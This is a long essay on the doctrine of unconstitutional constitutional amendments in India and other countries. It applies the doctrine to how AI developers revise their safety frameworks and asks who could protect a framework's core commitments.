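Parliament then tried to abolish the doctrine through the 42nd Amendment of 1976. This amendment changed 57 provisions, more than any other, according to *Assessing Constitutional Amendments* (2026), a survey on a website about India's constitution. Section 55 added two clauses to Article 368. One barred every court from questioning an amendment "on any ground", and the other declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. Section 4 extended Article 31C from laws for distributing wealth to laws serving any of the Directive Principles, the policy goals in Part IV of the constitution.

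Gandhi lost the 1977 election, and the next government repealed much of the amendment but left these provisions in place. The owners of Minerva Mills, a nationalised textile company, challenged them, and in 1980 the Supreme Court of India voided both sections. It held that the limit on the amending power is itself a basic feature, so Parliament could not remove it. The Court struck down section 4 because it left citizens no way to challenge a class of laws for violating equality and basic freedoms. Justice Bhagwati agreed about section 55 but would have kept section 4.

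Section 55 is the best example for the doctrine's supporters. Parliament had followed the amendment procedure correctly, so a court that reviewed only procedure would have had to uphold the section, even though it ended judicial review of all future amendments.

### The Ninth Schedule and the appointment of judges

Parliament could still shield a statute from fundamental rights challenges by adding it to the Ninth Schedule, which had grown from 13 laws to 284. In *I. R. Coelho v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007), nine judges considered how far the Schedule protected laws added after 24 April 1973. Chief Justice Sabharwal explained that the date mattered because the Court had announced the basic structure doctrine that day. The disputed additions included a Tamil Nadu land law that Parliament had placed in the Schedule through the 34th Amendment after courts struck down parts of it.

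The bench unanimously held that judicial review and the principles behind the most important fundamental rights belong to the basic structure. Parliament could still add laws to the Schedule, but courts could review any law added after the 1973 date. Courts had to consider the law's actual effect on rights, regardless of the form of the amendment that protected it. The bench did not strike down any amendment and sent the individual challenges to a smaller bench.

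The appointments case of 2015 was more controversial. Under the Court's own rulings, a group of its most senior judges had effectively chosen new judges since the 1990s. The 99th Amendment of 2014 gave that role to a commission made up of the chief justice, two other senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Parliament passed it almost unanimously, and more than half the states ratified it. The Court struck down the whole amendment by four to one. As Kini recounts, Justice Khehar found that the judges on the commission had too little weight to keep their primacy in appointments, and that including the law minister interfered with judicial independence and the separation of powers.

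Justice Chelameswar, dissenting, agreed that judicial independence was a basic feature but considered the judges' control over appointments only one way to secure it. His argument seems better, since many countries with independent courts give politicians a part in choosing judges. The majority had a real concern about government influence, but it protected a selection method the Court itself had devised.

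### The working test

A challenger has to show that the feature at stake is basic. In 1975, Justice Chandrachud set out how to decide this, and later courts have often followed him. A judge considers the feature's place in the constitution's scheme, its object and purpose, and how its loss would affect the constitution as an instrument of government. The feature must have some basis in the document, so a judge cannot add a principle just because it seems attractive.

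The judge then asks how badly the amendment affects the feature. The judgments use "alter", "damage", "destroy" and "emasculate" loosely, but the cases show a difference of degree. Parliament may alter a feature by changing the rules that express it, as long as the feature still works. Sikri accepted the change from "compensation" to an "amount", for example, because the state would still have to set the sum on rational principles. An arbitrary or illusory sum would have destroyed what remained of the right.

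Parliament damages a basic feature of the constitution when it leaves the feature in the text but prevents it from working. The 32nd Amendment let a state government modify or annul decisions of an administrative tribunal set up to review its actions. The tribunal could still hear cases, but the Court struck down the power in 1986 because it left the tribunal's decisions "impotent and sterile", as quoted by Kini. The 39th Amendment came closer to destroying a feature outright, because it left courts no law to apply to the elections it covered.

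In *M. Nagaraj & Others v. Union of India & Others* (2006), the Supreme Court of India added two more tests. Under the width test, the Court examines how far a new power extends and whether the constitution's existing limits on that power survive. Under the identity test, it examines whether the constitution, or the part that Parliament changed, is still recognisably the same afterwards. The case concerned four amendments on quotas in government jobs for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have long faced discrimination. One allowed quotas in promotions, and another, as Manupatra explains, let governments relax qualifying marks.

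The amendments passed both tests. Their width was acceptable because they permitted quotas without requiring them, and a state still had to show that the group was backward and under-represented and that administration would stay efficient. Reserved posts were also still capped at 50%. The amendments passed the identity test because equality in Indian law already allowed special measures for disadvantaged groups, so its basic form was unchanged. The Court upheld the amendments partly by insisting on conditions that their text did not fully spell out, as the German judges did in the 2004 bugging case.

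The same tests give the opposite answer for section 55 of the 42nd Amendment. Its terms gave Parliament unlimited power to amend the constitution, and no court could have enforced any limit that remained. It would also have changed the constitution's identity by giving Parliament control over a document that had constrained it.

The two *Nagaraj* tests are less useful in closer cases because they don't specify how broadly a judge should describe the basic feature. In November 2022 the Court voted three to two to uphold the 103rd Amendment, which allowed a quota for poorer citizens but excluded groups already covered by caste-based quotas. Justice Maheshwari, in the majority, thought the exclusion left the essence of equality intact. Justice S. Ravindra Bhat, dissenting in *EWS Reservations Judgment*, thought it violated equality to exclude the poor among the most disadvantaged castes. The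 appointments case also depended on how the feature was described. The commission might have passed if the feature was judicial independence, but it was bound to fail if the feature was the judges' primacy in appointments.

When an amendment fails review, the Court usually removes only the offending clause, provided the rest can work without it. A reviewer of AI safety frameworks would need a similar power. Zhu found that a single revision can contain dozens of material changes, and a reviewer that could only accept or reject the whole document would probably let many objectionable changes through.

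The Court has not settled whether the doctrine also applies to ordinary statutes. The Wire notes that in *Kuldip Nayar* the Court confined it to constitutional amendments, although at least three earlier decisions had used it against ordinary laws. In November 2025 the Court struck down parts of a 2021 statute on tribunals for violating judicial independence and the separation of powers. Parliament had re-enacted, with small changes, provisions the Court had already rejected.

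### Courts that adopted the doctrine and courts that refused

Bangladesh's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1989, in *Anwar Hossain Chowdhury v. Bangladesh*. The Eighth Amendment had split the High Court Division into permanent regional benches. Three of the four judges voided this change, holding that a single high court with nationwide jurisdiction was part of the structure of a unitary state. The dissenting judge held that Parliament was entitled to reorganise the court in this way.

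Later Bangladeshi cases show how much can depend on the judges, who may agree that democracy is a basic feature but disagree about what it requires. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1996 had created neutral caretaker governments to run the country during elections. In 2011 a narrow majority of the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, voided the amendment, holding that an unelected government was incompatible with democracy. In November 2025 the Appellate Division set that judgment aside as mistaken and revived the caretaker system, starting with the election after next. Supporters say the system protects free elections, which are also part of democracy.

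After the 2011 ruling, Bangladesh's parliament passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which abolished the caretaker system and made large parts of the constitution unamendable. In December 2024 the High Court Division struck down that eternity clause along with other parts of the amendment, and the case went to appeal. The 2024 ruling fits Roznai's argument that the amending power cannot permanently bind itself.

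Colombia's Constitutional Court developed a similar limit in 2003 while reviewing a law that called a referendum on constitutional reforms. The constitution lets the Court review amendments only for procedural defects. The Court reasoned that a body cannot properly follow an amendment procedure it has no power to use, and that the power to reform the constitution does not include the power to replace it with another. The Turkish court later reasoned similarly in the headscarf case.

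Under Colombia's substitution test, the Court identifies an essential element of the constitution, shows where the text supports it, and asks whether the amendment replaces it with something opposite or entirely different. Contradicting the existing text is not enough to fail the test, since every amendment does that. In 2005 the Court allowed an amendment that let a president serve a second consecutive term. In 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third term, partly because of procedural defects and partly because twelve years in office would let one president appoint too many of the officials meant to check him.

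Singapore's High Court rejected the doctrine in 1989, in *Teo Soh Lung v. Minister for Home Affairs*. Parliament had amended the constitution to restrict judicial review of detention without trial, and a detained lawyer argued that this destroyed the constitution's basic structure. Justice Chua replied that the framers could have written limits on amendment into the constitution but had not. He also distinguished India's constitution, which, unlike Singapore's, was drafted by a constituent assembly. He thought judges who invented limits would be taking over Parliament's legislative function. The Court of Appeal later decided the case without settling the point. In 2022, Kenya's Supreme Court also declined to adopt the doctrine.

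Chua's reasoning resembles that of the *Kesavananda* dissenters, though his point about origins makes it more specific to Singapore. But it is little help with an amendment like section 55, where Parliament uses its amending power to remove the remaining checks on that power.

### Do the judges invent the list?

Critics object that judges make up the basic features as they go along. Since 1973 the Court has added or spelled out several, including free and fair elections, judicial review, the limited amending power and the high courts' jurisdiction. Some judges defend leaving the list open. One opinion in the Supreme Court of India's *EWS Reservations Judgment* quotes an earlier case that called it "hazardous to define" the basic structure, because what is basic does not stay the same for all time. That view is reasonable for a court, but it confirms the critics' point that Parliament cannot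 consult a settled list before it acts.

The usual reply is that the Court has built the list case by case, giving reasons and ruling on actual amendments, and has struck down very few. The available counts support the claim that it has struck down few. India has amended its constitution more than a hundred times. By August 2026, according to *Assessing Constitutional Amendments*, the Court had struck down one amendment entirely and parts of five others in basic structure cases, plus most of another on procedural grounds. Kini's 2021 count of one whole and seven partial invalidations covers the same cases, but counts the 42nd Amendment twice because two judgments struck down parts of it.

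| Amendment | Case | What the Court struck down | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | *Kesavananda*, 1973 | Bar on checking a law's declared purpose | Judicial review |
| 39th | *Indira Gandhi*, 1975 | Special rules for the prime minister's and speaker's elections | Free elections, equality, rule of law |
| 42nd | *Minerva Mills*, 1980 | Unlimited amending power; wider immunity for certain laws | Limited amending power, fundamental rights |
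| 32nd | *Sambamurthy*, 1986 | State government's veto over a tribunal | Judicial review |
| 52nd | *Kihoto Hollohan*, 1992 | Bar on court cases about legislators' disqualification | Missing state ratification |
| 42nd | *Chandra Kumar*, 1997 | Exclusion of high courts from tribunal cases | Judicial review |
| 99th | Appointments case, 2015 | Entire amendment | Judicial independence |
| 97th | *Rajendra Shah*, 2021 | Most rules on cooperative societies | Missing state ratification |

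Even the low count slightly overstates the doctrine's effect. *Assessing Constitutional Amendments* includes the 52nd Amendment among the basic structure cases, but the majority in *Kihoto Hollohan* struck out the clause mainly because the states had not ratified it. Without that case, the doctrine accounts for one complete and four partial invalidations in more than fifty years. The count does not measure how many amendments Parliament dropped or softened because it expected to lose in court.

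A low count also doesn't resolve the complaint about legitimacy. Chief Justice Surya Kant argued in a lecture on 2 December 2026 that fundamental rights do not depend on the preferences of an electoral majority (Hindustan Times, *Fundamental rights do not depend on preferences of electoral majority*, 2026). Many critics would accept this and still ask why judges should have the last word on what those rights and the other basic features are.

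Their suspicion is more plausible because nearly all the provisions the Court struck down under the doctrine reduced the power of courts. The Court had good reason for some of these decisions, since a court without the power of review cannot protect any other feature, and Parliament repeatedly tried to take that power away. But that reason does not explain the decision on the 99th Amendment, which left judicial review in place and changed only who chose the judges.

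## Is a power to amend also a power to destroy?

Those who defend limits on amendment start from a theory about where the power to amend comes from. The argument has four steps:

1. The makers of a constitution delegate the power to amend it.
2. Someone who holds a delegated power may not use it to abolish the source of that power.
3. Some changes replace a constitution with a different one, even if the legislature calls them amendments and follows the amendment procedure.
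4. Someone other than the legislature must therefore be able to recognise a replacement and refuse it legal effect.

### A delegated power

In his 1789 pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?*, the French political writer Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès distinguished constituent power, a nation's power to make its constitution, from the constituted powers that the constitution creates, such as the legislature. He thought a constitution could bind the constituted powers but never the nation, which existed before it. The power to amend fits neither category well. As Roznai explains, it resembles constituent power because it produces constitutional rules and can reshape every other institution. But it exists only because a clause in the constitution grants it, and whoever uses it must follow that clause.

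The French National Assembly faced this question in 1791, when some deputies denied that it could place any limit on the nation's power to change the constitution. A deputy named Frochot proposed one procedure for partial change and a harder one for total change. The Assembly rejected his plan, but Antoine Barnave borrowed the distinction to argue that the constitution could regulate partial change, but that total change belonged to the nation and could not be regulated. The constitution of 1791, which lasted less than a year, recognised the nation's right to change it but allowed amendments only to articles that had proved inconvenient in practice.

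In 1928 the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that a legislature could amend a constitution's many lesser rules but not the people's fundamental political decisions, such as choosing a republic over a monarchy. But this limit did not apply to anyone who could claim to be making a new constitution for the people. In 1933 Schmitt defended Hitler's Enabling Act as the provisional constitution of a new Germany.

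Roznai combines the two approaches by comparing the legislature to a trustee. The legislature must follow the amendment procedure and any written limits, and he infers three unwritten limits. It may not destroy the constitution, or the basic principles that give the constitution its identity, and it must act in good faith. It may not, for example, pass an ordinary law as an amendment just to prevent courts from reviewing it.

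Critics object that delegating a power does not in itself establish how far the power reaches, since a principal can give an agent very wide powers. The Turkish scholar Kemal Gözler accepts the distinction between making and amending a constitution, but he does not think it limits the content of amendments beyond what the text forbids. Roznai replies that even a blank cheque serves some purpose, and that the purpose here is to amend the constitution, not to destroy it. This is convincing in extreme cases, since nobody would read permission to manage a house as permission to burn it down. It is less helpful in disputes about secularism or the appointment of judges, because those are disputes about what the principal wanted.

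The ban on abolishing the source of one's own authority also covers less than courts have claimed. The German scholar Dietrich Conrad, whom Justice Khanna quoted in *Kesavananda*, wrote that an amending body cannot change the "fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". Conrad later remarked that the image is almost an argument by itself. Taken literally, though, it protects only the few features that a parliament's authority depends on, such as free elections and the amendment clause. A parliament that abolished federalism could still claim its power from the voters.

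### The dead hand

Roznai quotes Thomas Paine's remark that all delegated power is a trust. In the same work, *Rights of Man*, Paine also ridiculed governing from beyond the grave, and his complaint is the oldest objection to unamendable provisions. Few Germans alive today could have voted in 1949, and it is not obvious why the politicians of that year should decide what their great-grandchildren may change. Every constitution binds later generations to some extent, but most let them amend what they dislike.

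Roznai, in *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, accepts that unamendable provisions give the past more weight, but argues that they restrict only the legislature and reserve the most important decisions for the people, who can still make a new constitution. This is a good answer where the people have a practical way to make one. India's constitution contains no procedure for calling a new constituent assembly, and Germany's Article 146 does not say who may call one. The power reserved for the people is of little use if they can exercise it only through revolution.

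Making a constitution easier to replace also carries a risk. Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets 15% of registered voters call a constituent assembly, but it also lets the president start the process. In 2017 President Nicolás Maduro called one without first holding a referendum. His supporters filled the assembly, and it took over powers of the opposition-controlled legislature.

A narrower reply to the dead-hand objection seems stronger. A majority that abolishes elections binds its successors far more tightly than the founders did, because it takes away their means of changing anything. The objection is therefore weak against limits that protect free elections and open debate, but much stronger against limits that protect a policy, such as Portugal's old clause on collective ownership.

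In *Weak Constitutionalism* (2012), the legal theorist Joel Colón-Ríos ties a constitution's democratic legitimacy to whether the people took part in making it and can remake it. On this view, if a dictator or a small elite wrote the constitution, the people delegated nothing, and a court that protects its basic structure is protecting their work.

Chile became a democracy largely by amending the constitution its military government wrote in 1980, and Hungary by amending the one adopted under communist rule in 1949. These amendments changed the constitutions' basic principles, so a court that strictly enforced the original structure would have had to void them. Roznai would have preferred a clean break, and he points out that continuity with the old constitution slowed Chile's democratisation. But Chile's reformers had to negotiate with a military that still held power, so a clean break may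 not have been possible. The better reply is to protect a constitution's basic principles only if they are democratic, which means giving up the claim that delegation alone justifies limiting the amendment power.

### Amending and replacing

Even if a legitimate delegation did take place, a reviewer still has to tell an amendment from a replacement, and critics say nobody can do this reliably. Roznai borrows an analogy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who compared a constitution to a two-hundred-year-old house that is still the same house after many repairs and extensions.

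The analogy shows that a constitution can change a great deal and keep its identity, but not which change would make it lose that identity. Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed a president to serve two consecutive terms but not a third. Its reasons were good, but nobody could have derived that limit from the constitution's text.

Legal boundaries are often vague, but some cases are still clear. An amendment that makes the presidency hereditary, for example, replaces a republic by any definition. A reviewer can strike down only such clear cases and otherwise give the legislature the benefit of the doubt. This approach risks the gradual decay that the German dissenters feared in 1970, because a court that examines each amendment separately may not notice that together they have replaced the constitution.

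### Why a court?

A limit can exist without a court to enforce it. Landau (2013), in *Should the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments Doctrine be Part of the Canon?*, describes the problem with judicial enforcement as "a kind of ultimate counter-majoritarian difficulty". When judges strike down an ordinary law, a large enough majority can overrule them by amending the constitution. If judges can also strike down the amendment, the majority loses that last resort.

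Roznai argues that judicial review of amendments keeps the legislature from taking a decision that belongs to the people. But judges also hold delegated power under the same constitution, so the theory that limits the legislature should limit them too. The first three steps of the argument show at most that the legislature should not be the only judge of its own powers, and they leave open who else should judge them. In Sweden, for example, voters have a chance to stop a constitutional amendment because parliament must pass it twice, with an election in between.

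The case for courts is therefore practical, and it depends on judges being independent. Judges can act quickly, must give reasons, and would not gain a longer term in office from most amendments.

### Courts that removed presidential term limits

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term. Article 374 prohibited amending this limit, and under Article 239 anyone who tried to change it would lose their office and be barred from holding office for ten years. In June 2009, the military forced President Manuel Zelaya onto a plane to Costa Rica because he was pressing ahead with a vote on calling a constituent assembly. Congress justified his removal by claiming that he had violated Article 239.

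Six years later, many of the same politicians wanted to remove the limit, and Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, recounts how they did it. In late 2012 Congress, led by the National Party, had illegally replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. A former president and fifteen National Party legislators then asked the new Chamber to strike down the term limit, and on 22 April 2015 it did. The judges hinted at the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments, claimed that the limit violated voters' free choice and freedom of speech, and added that Honduras no longer needed it. The National Party's president won a second term at the next election, in 2017.

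The reasoning was poor even on the doctrine's own terms. The theory of delegation explains why a constitution's makers can bind those who amend it, but the one-term limit was part of the original constitution, not an amendment. In *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) therefore treat the case as something new, because the court struck down part of the original constitution. They cite the amendment scholar Richard Albert, who argues that the judges made a fundamental change that only the people could make. Germany's Constitutional Court had accepted in passing in 1951 that an original provision could be void, but it has never voided one.

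Six years before the Honduran ruling, a Nicaraguan court under President Daniel Ortega's control used the doctrine to strike down term limits there, Landau and Sheppard (2015) report in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*. In Bolivia, voters narrowly rejected an amendment in February 2016 that would have let President Evo Morales run again. The country's Constitutional Tribunal let him run anyway in November 2017, holding that the right to take part in politics under the American Convention on Human Rights took priority over the constitution's term limit. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, concluded in 2021 that it contains no right to indefinite re-election.

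Bolivia's judges relied on a treaty, not on the basic structure of the constitution, which weakens the charge against the doctrine. A court that wants to please a president will find some legal basis. It can also simply approve a change the president wants. In 2014, according to Landau, Ecuador's Constitutional Court let President Rafael Correa abolish term limits through the easiest amendment procedure, which needed only the votes of a Congress he dominated. Still, the doctrine gives such a court an unusually powerful tool, because no amendment can reverse its decision.

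Courts have also used unamendable provisions to defend term limits. In May 2009 Niger's Constitutional Court relied on one when it ruled that President Mamadou Tandja's planned referendum on staying in office was unconstitutional. He dissolved the court and held the referendum, and soldiers overthrew him the following February. Landau and colleagues quote the constitutional scholar Sujit Choudhry's list of 22 African and Latin American countries where attempts to loosen or remove presidential term limits have caused constitutional conflict, so some protection is needed.

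Turkey's headscarf ruling of 2008 may also have been an abuse, though no president had captured the court. In February, 411 of the 550 members of parliament had voted for two amendments that did not mention headscarves. One required equal treatment in public services, and the other prohibited depriving anyone of access to higher education for a reason not written in law. The judges found, by nine votes to two, that the amendments would undermine secularism. They read that principle so strictly that a large elected majority could not let adult students choose their own clothes. A written list of protected principles like Turkey's does little to restrain a court that reads them this broadly.

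### Dixon and Landau's safeguards

Landau calls the underlying problem abusive constitutionalism, the use of constitutional change to make a country less democratic. Dixon and Landau (2022) point out in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that people use the same legal mechanisms to erode democracies and to restore them. A rule that made every amendment harder would hinder repair as well as abuse.

In a 2015 article on "a limited doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendment", Dixon and Landau propose narrowing what courts may strike down. In their view, judges should intervene only if an amendment, considered alongside the other changes happening around it, seriously threatens democracy. Judges should also check whether other constitutional democracies treat a principle as fundamental before they do so themselves. In later work, Dixon and Landau favour tiered constitutions, which make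 a few vital provisions much harder to amend and leave the rest flexible.

Both tests would have supported upholding Turkey's headscarf amendments, because most democracies let university students wear headscarves and the amendments did not affect elections or opposition parties. Under the same tests, the Honduran ruling would have been wrong, because presidential democracies commonly limit terms and a one-term limit protects democracy. But the Honduran judges were unwilling to apply such tests. They appealed to international human rights, as the Bolivian judges did two years later, so asking courts to consider foreign and international law does not restrain judges who pick the sources that suit them.

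Even an independent court may adopt the doctrine without its limits. In December 2020, Chile's Constitutional Tribunal cited the 2015 article when it struck down a temporary constitutional amendment, according to FSU College of Law's *Professor Landau's Scholarship Cited*. The amendment let people withdraw money from their pension accounts, which posed little threat to democracy. The Tribunal objected that Congress had used an amendment to get around the president's exclusive right to propose pension laws. That objection fits Roznai's good-faith limit better than Dixon and Landau's narrow test.

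The cases suggest that a reviewing body's independence matters more than the test it applies. A good test makes honest judges more careful and helps outsiders spot a bad ruling, but it does not stop a majority that can replace four of five judges.

### The missing author of a company policy

The argument for limits fails for a safety framework because it requires a higher authority that wrote the original text and delegated a limited power to amend it. Anthropic's board itself adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy and approves every revision. If Roznai is right that no body can bind itself, the board's new policy always overrides its old one.

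The ban on abolishing the source of one's authority does not help protect a safety framework either. A parliament that destroys the constitution destroys the legal basis of its own power, but a board that deletes its safety framework remains the board because its authority comes from the company's charter and company law.

The distinction between amending and replacing still applies. An outsider can reasonably argue that a framework built around a stop condition becomes a different policy when that condition is removed. But without a delegation of power, this argument supports only a demand that the company admit it has replaced the old policy, not a claim that the new one is void.

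A supporter of review could answer that constitutional authorship is partly a fiction too. India's Constituent Assembly became the provisional parliament in 1950, so largely the same people wrote the constitution and passed its First Amendment in 1951. Lawyers treat them as having acted first for the people and then under the people's constitution. If an assembly can act in two capacities, perhaps a board can as well. But the assembly claimed to act for a nation that existed apart from its members and would soon vote on whether to keep them in office. A board would have to name a comparable group that it acts for.

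A company's founders are one candidate for the role of constitution-maker. If they write a safety commitment into the charter, the board receives its powers subject to that commitment, much as Parliament does under a constitution. This formal parallel is weaker in practice because founders often sit on the board and hold many of the votes needed to change the charter, so the same few people may both write the commitment and control its amendment.

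Shareholders are more clearly separate from the board, and they elect directors much as voters elect a parliament. But a principal can release an agent from its instructions, so if the shareholders are the author, a board that guts the safety framework with their approval has done nothing wrong. Investors may well want a weaker framework if the stronger one delays a profitable model, and most of the people a dangerous model would harm are not shareholders.

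A trust could represent those people if its founding document told its trustees to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest among existing bodies, but the board only has to consult it about revisions. The Trust would be an author in the sense the theory requires if it adopted the core commitments itself and let the board fill in the details. With only a veto it would be a guardian, though this may protect the policy just as well. A veto also requires no theory of delegation, because a revision without the Trust's consent would violate the procedure.

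A regulator or legislature fits the theory best. South Africa's transition from apartheid offers a model. In 1993 the negotiating parties agreed on 34 principles for the final constitution, and in 1996 the Constitutional Court refused to certify the elected assembly's first draft because parts of it did not comply. A law could likewise set minimum contents for every safety framework and leave developers to write the rest, and a court could void any revision that fell below the minimum. California's SB 53 does not go that far, since it lets developers choose most of their own commitments. The government would also choose the protected content, and a later government could weaken it.

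The remaining possibility is that a body can bind itself by making a promise on which others rely. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court considered a Georgia law that cancelled an earlier, corrupt sale of public land. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal an earlier legislature's laws, but he held that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers who had paid for it in good faith.

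Employees, customers and governments may act on a developer's safety commitments, for instance by taking a job or buying access to a model. Such reliance would protect only those people, usually through compensation, and a later revision would still apply to everyone else. They would also struggle to show that they had relied on a commitment staying in place, because anyone reading a policy with a revision clause can see that it may change. A developer that wanted others to rely on a stop condition would have to promise someone with the right to sue that it would not use the revision clause on that condition.

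## Who defines the core: a written list or a reviewer's reading

A reviewing body that can void a revision has to know which content it is protecting. A listed core settles this in advance by naming every protected item, as Germany's Article 79(3) does. Anything not on the list can be revised, however important it is. With an implied core, the document names no protected items, so the reviewer reads it as a whole and infers which commitments it could not lose without becoming a different policy, much as India's Supreme Court does with the constitution.

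A written list fixes the core before anyone proposes a revision, while a reviewer who infers the core decides what belongs to it when ruling on one. In both cases the reviewer must also judge whether a revision harms a protected item enough to count as removing or emptying it, so a list narrows the reviewer's discretion without ending it. The German judges of 1970 had a list and still split five to three over what it means to "affect" a principle.

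### Notice, discretion and mistakes

A written list lets people drafting a revision check what is protected before they start. It also gives the reviewer a better answer to the charge of overreach. Garlicki and Roznai, in *Introduction*, a 2019 overview of unamendable provisions in Europe, argue that a court enforcing an eternity clause can claim to follow the constitution's original logic, so the argument shifts to how far the court should defer to the legislature. They think review is hardest to justify when judges rely on a general idea such as "the basic structure" with no basis in the text.

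In January 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down a 2014 constitutional amendment on vetting of judges and judicial candidates by the national security authority. The Slovak constitution has no eternity clause, so parliament had no list of protected principles to consult when it passed the amendment. The Court relied on an "implicit substantive core" of democracy and the rule of law that it found in the constitution, including the separation of powers and independent courts. According to Garlicki and Roznai, no European court had struck down an amendment on this basis before.

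Some evidence suggests that reviewers can apply written rules consistently. Zhu gave two Claude models a codebook and a sample of fifty commitments, then compared their answers with the study's own. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, both models scored 0.92 on whether a developer had kept, weakened, removed or otherwise changed a commitment. A blind second coding of 249 harder cases scored 0.78. Human reviewers might agree less. The exercise also tested only whether and how a commitment had changed, not whether it was essential, which reviewers would also have to judge if the core were implied.

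An implied core handles unforeseen changes better than a written list. Under a footnote in OpenAI's second framework, a model made by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing another model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. Someone drafting a list might protect the threshold and never think of derived models. Safety frameworks are also poor at anticipating new dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve scored zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

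A written list can also lock in mistakes. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a better measure. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with risk reports every three to six months. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but a list that protected the old triggers would have tied Anthropic to what it had openly called a stopgap. A reviewer working from an implied core could have let Anthropic drop the triggers while still protecting regular assessment. But a reviewer can make mistakes too, and the developer cannot correct those by revising the document. Bangladesh's highest court took fourteen years to reverse its own ruling against caretaker governments.

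### How a developer can empty a listed core

A developer can remove most of a list's effect without changing a word of it. Nobody had entrenched the commitments in the following examples, so the developers were free to make these changes, and the examples are not evidence of bad faith.

One way to weaken a listed commitment without removing it is to redefine a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework has a level for models that accelerate AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this level if it "can or has been" used to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Removing the twofold figure is the most visible change, but the other two matter as much. The baseline no longer has dates, and a model that could double the pace of progress no longer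 meets the definition until someone has used it to do so. If a list had protected "the threshold for automated AI research", that threshold would still have been in the framework after all three changes.

Google DeepMind could reply that the figure was only an example. Zhu's codebook does treat words after "e.g." as illustrations, which a developer can change without altering the rule. Zhu still coded the edit as a weakening because it removed the only number in the definition. That seems right, since an outsider can no longer tell how fast "substantially" is.

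xAI went further in June 2026. Its previous framework had accepted a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The new version replaced the number with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". The old standard was lax, so a list that froze it would have protected very little. But it did at least allow outsiders to check the result. Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit limits on risk make it easier to see when a developer weakens its standards, and they found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining such limits in terms outsiders could verify.

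Developers can also move a commitment to another document. Until version 3.0, Anthropic's policy called for plans to audit its security programme. Anthropic expected these plans to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its security controls, and tests by expert attackers "recognized in competitive challenges". Zhu found the nearest surviving text in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed" but omits the sample audit and the standard for the testers.

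Any protection in the Responsible Scaling Policy would have covered only that document. Zhu first classed the audits as removed, then changed this to relocated after a second look. The comparison relies on the July 2026 version of the Compliance Framework because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier ones. Only eight of the 230 weakenings Zhu counted were relocations, but on the strict reading the developers' own accounts failed to identify six of the eight.

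A company can change who judges its compliance without changing the commitment itself. In February 2025, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, outside experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. By August, according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI said only that it "may" give such teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI could keep the same safeguards, but it was no longer committed to having outsiders test them. Google DeepMind's removal of its three named councils has a similar effect.

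A new exception elsewhere in the document can have the same effect. OpenAI's second framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when it makes decisions about deployment. A reviewer who checked only whether the listed safeguards were still there would miss both changes.

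Finally, a developer can replace the whole document. In April 2026 Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in which Zhu counted 57 new commitments and 24 material changes to old ones. If Meta had put a list in the first document, it could have claimed the list did not apply to the second. Countries have the same problem. Garlicki and Roznai quote the Hungarian scholar Gábor Halmai, who thinks neither explicit nor implied limits on amendment would have stopped his country's government from adopting a new constitution.

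### Dismemberment

Richard Albert's *Constitutional Amendment and Dismemberment* (2018) reserves the word "amendment" for changes that correct or develop a constitution in keeping with its existing design. It uses "dismemberment" for a change that goes through the amendment procedure but deliberately breaks with the constitution's fundamental rights, structure or identity. The term is not always a criticism. Albert's examples include the amendments after the American Civil War, which dismantled a constitutional order that had protected slavery.

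The concept of dismemberment is useful for assessing safety frameworks because it depends on what a revision does, not on how much text it changes. A developer might dismember a framework by deleting one stop condition, but could redraft the whole document without dismembering it by keeping every protection. The concept also covers emptying, since a developer can dismember a commitment by changing its definitions.

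Albert's remedy is less useful here. He would allow a dismemberment if it passed by the procedure the constitution's makers originally used to ratify it, which is often harder than the amendment procedure. A company's board usually adopts its safety framework by an ordinary vote, so the same rule would require only another ordinary vote. As with the distinction between amending and replacing, all that remains is a demand for candour about the change. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0 of its framework, and contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened commitments without clear justification.

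### How much would a short list have reached?

A list limited to thresholds and their consequences seems a natural choice, because they determine when a developer must act and what it must do. Zhu's study, which sorts commitments into nine categories, allows a rough test of how much such a list would cover. Six categories concern evidence of danger: what the developer evaluates, its thresholds, its methods, the role of outsiders, what the developer discloses, and the consequences of a result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation.

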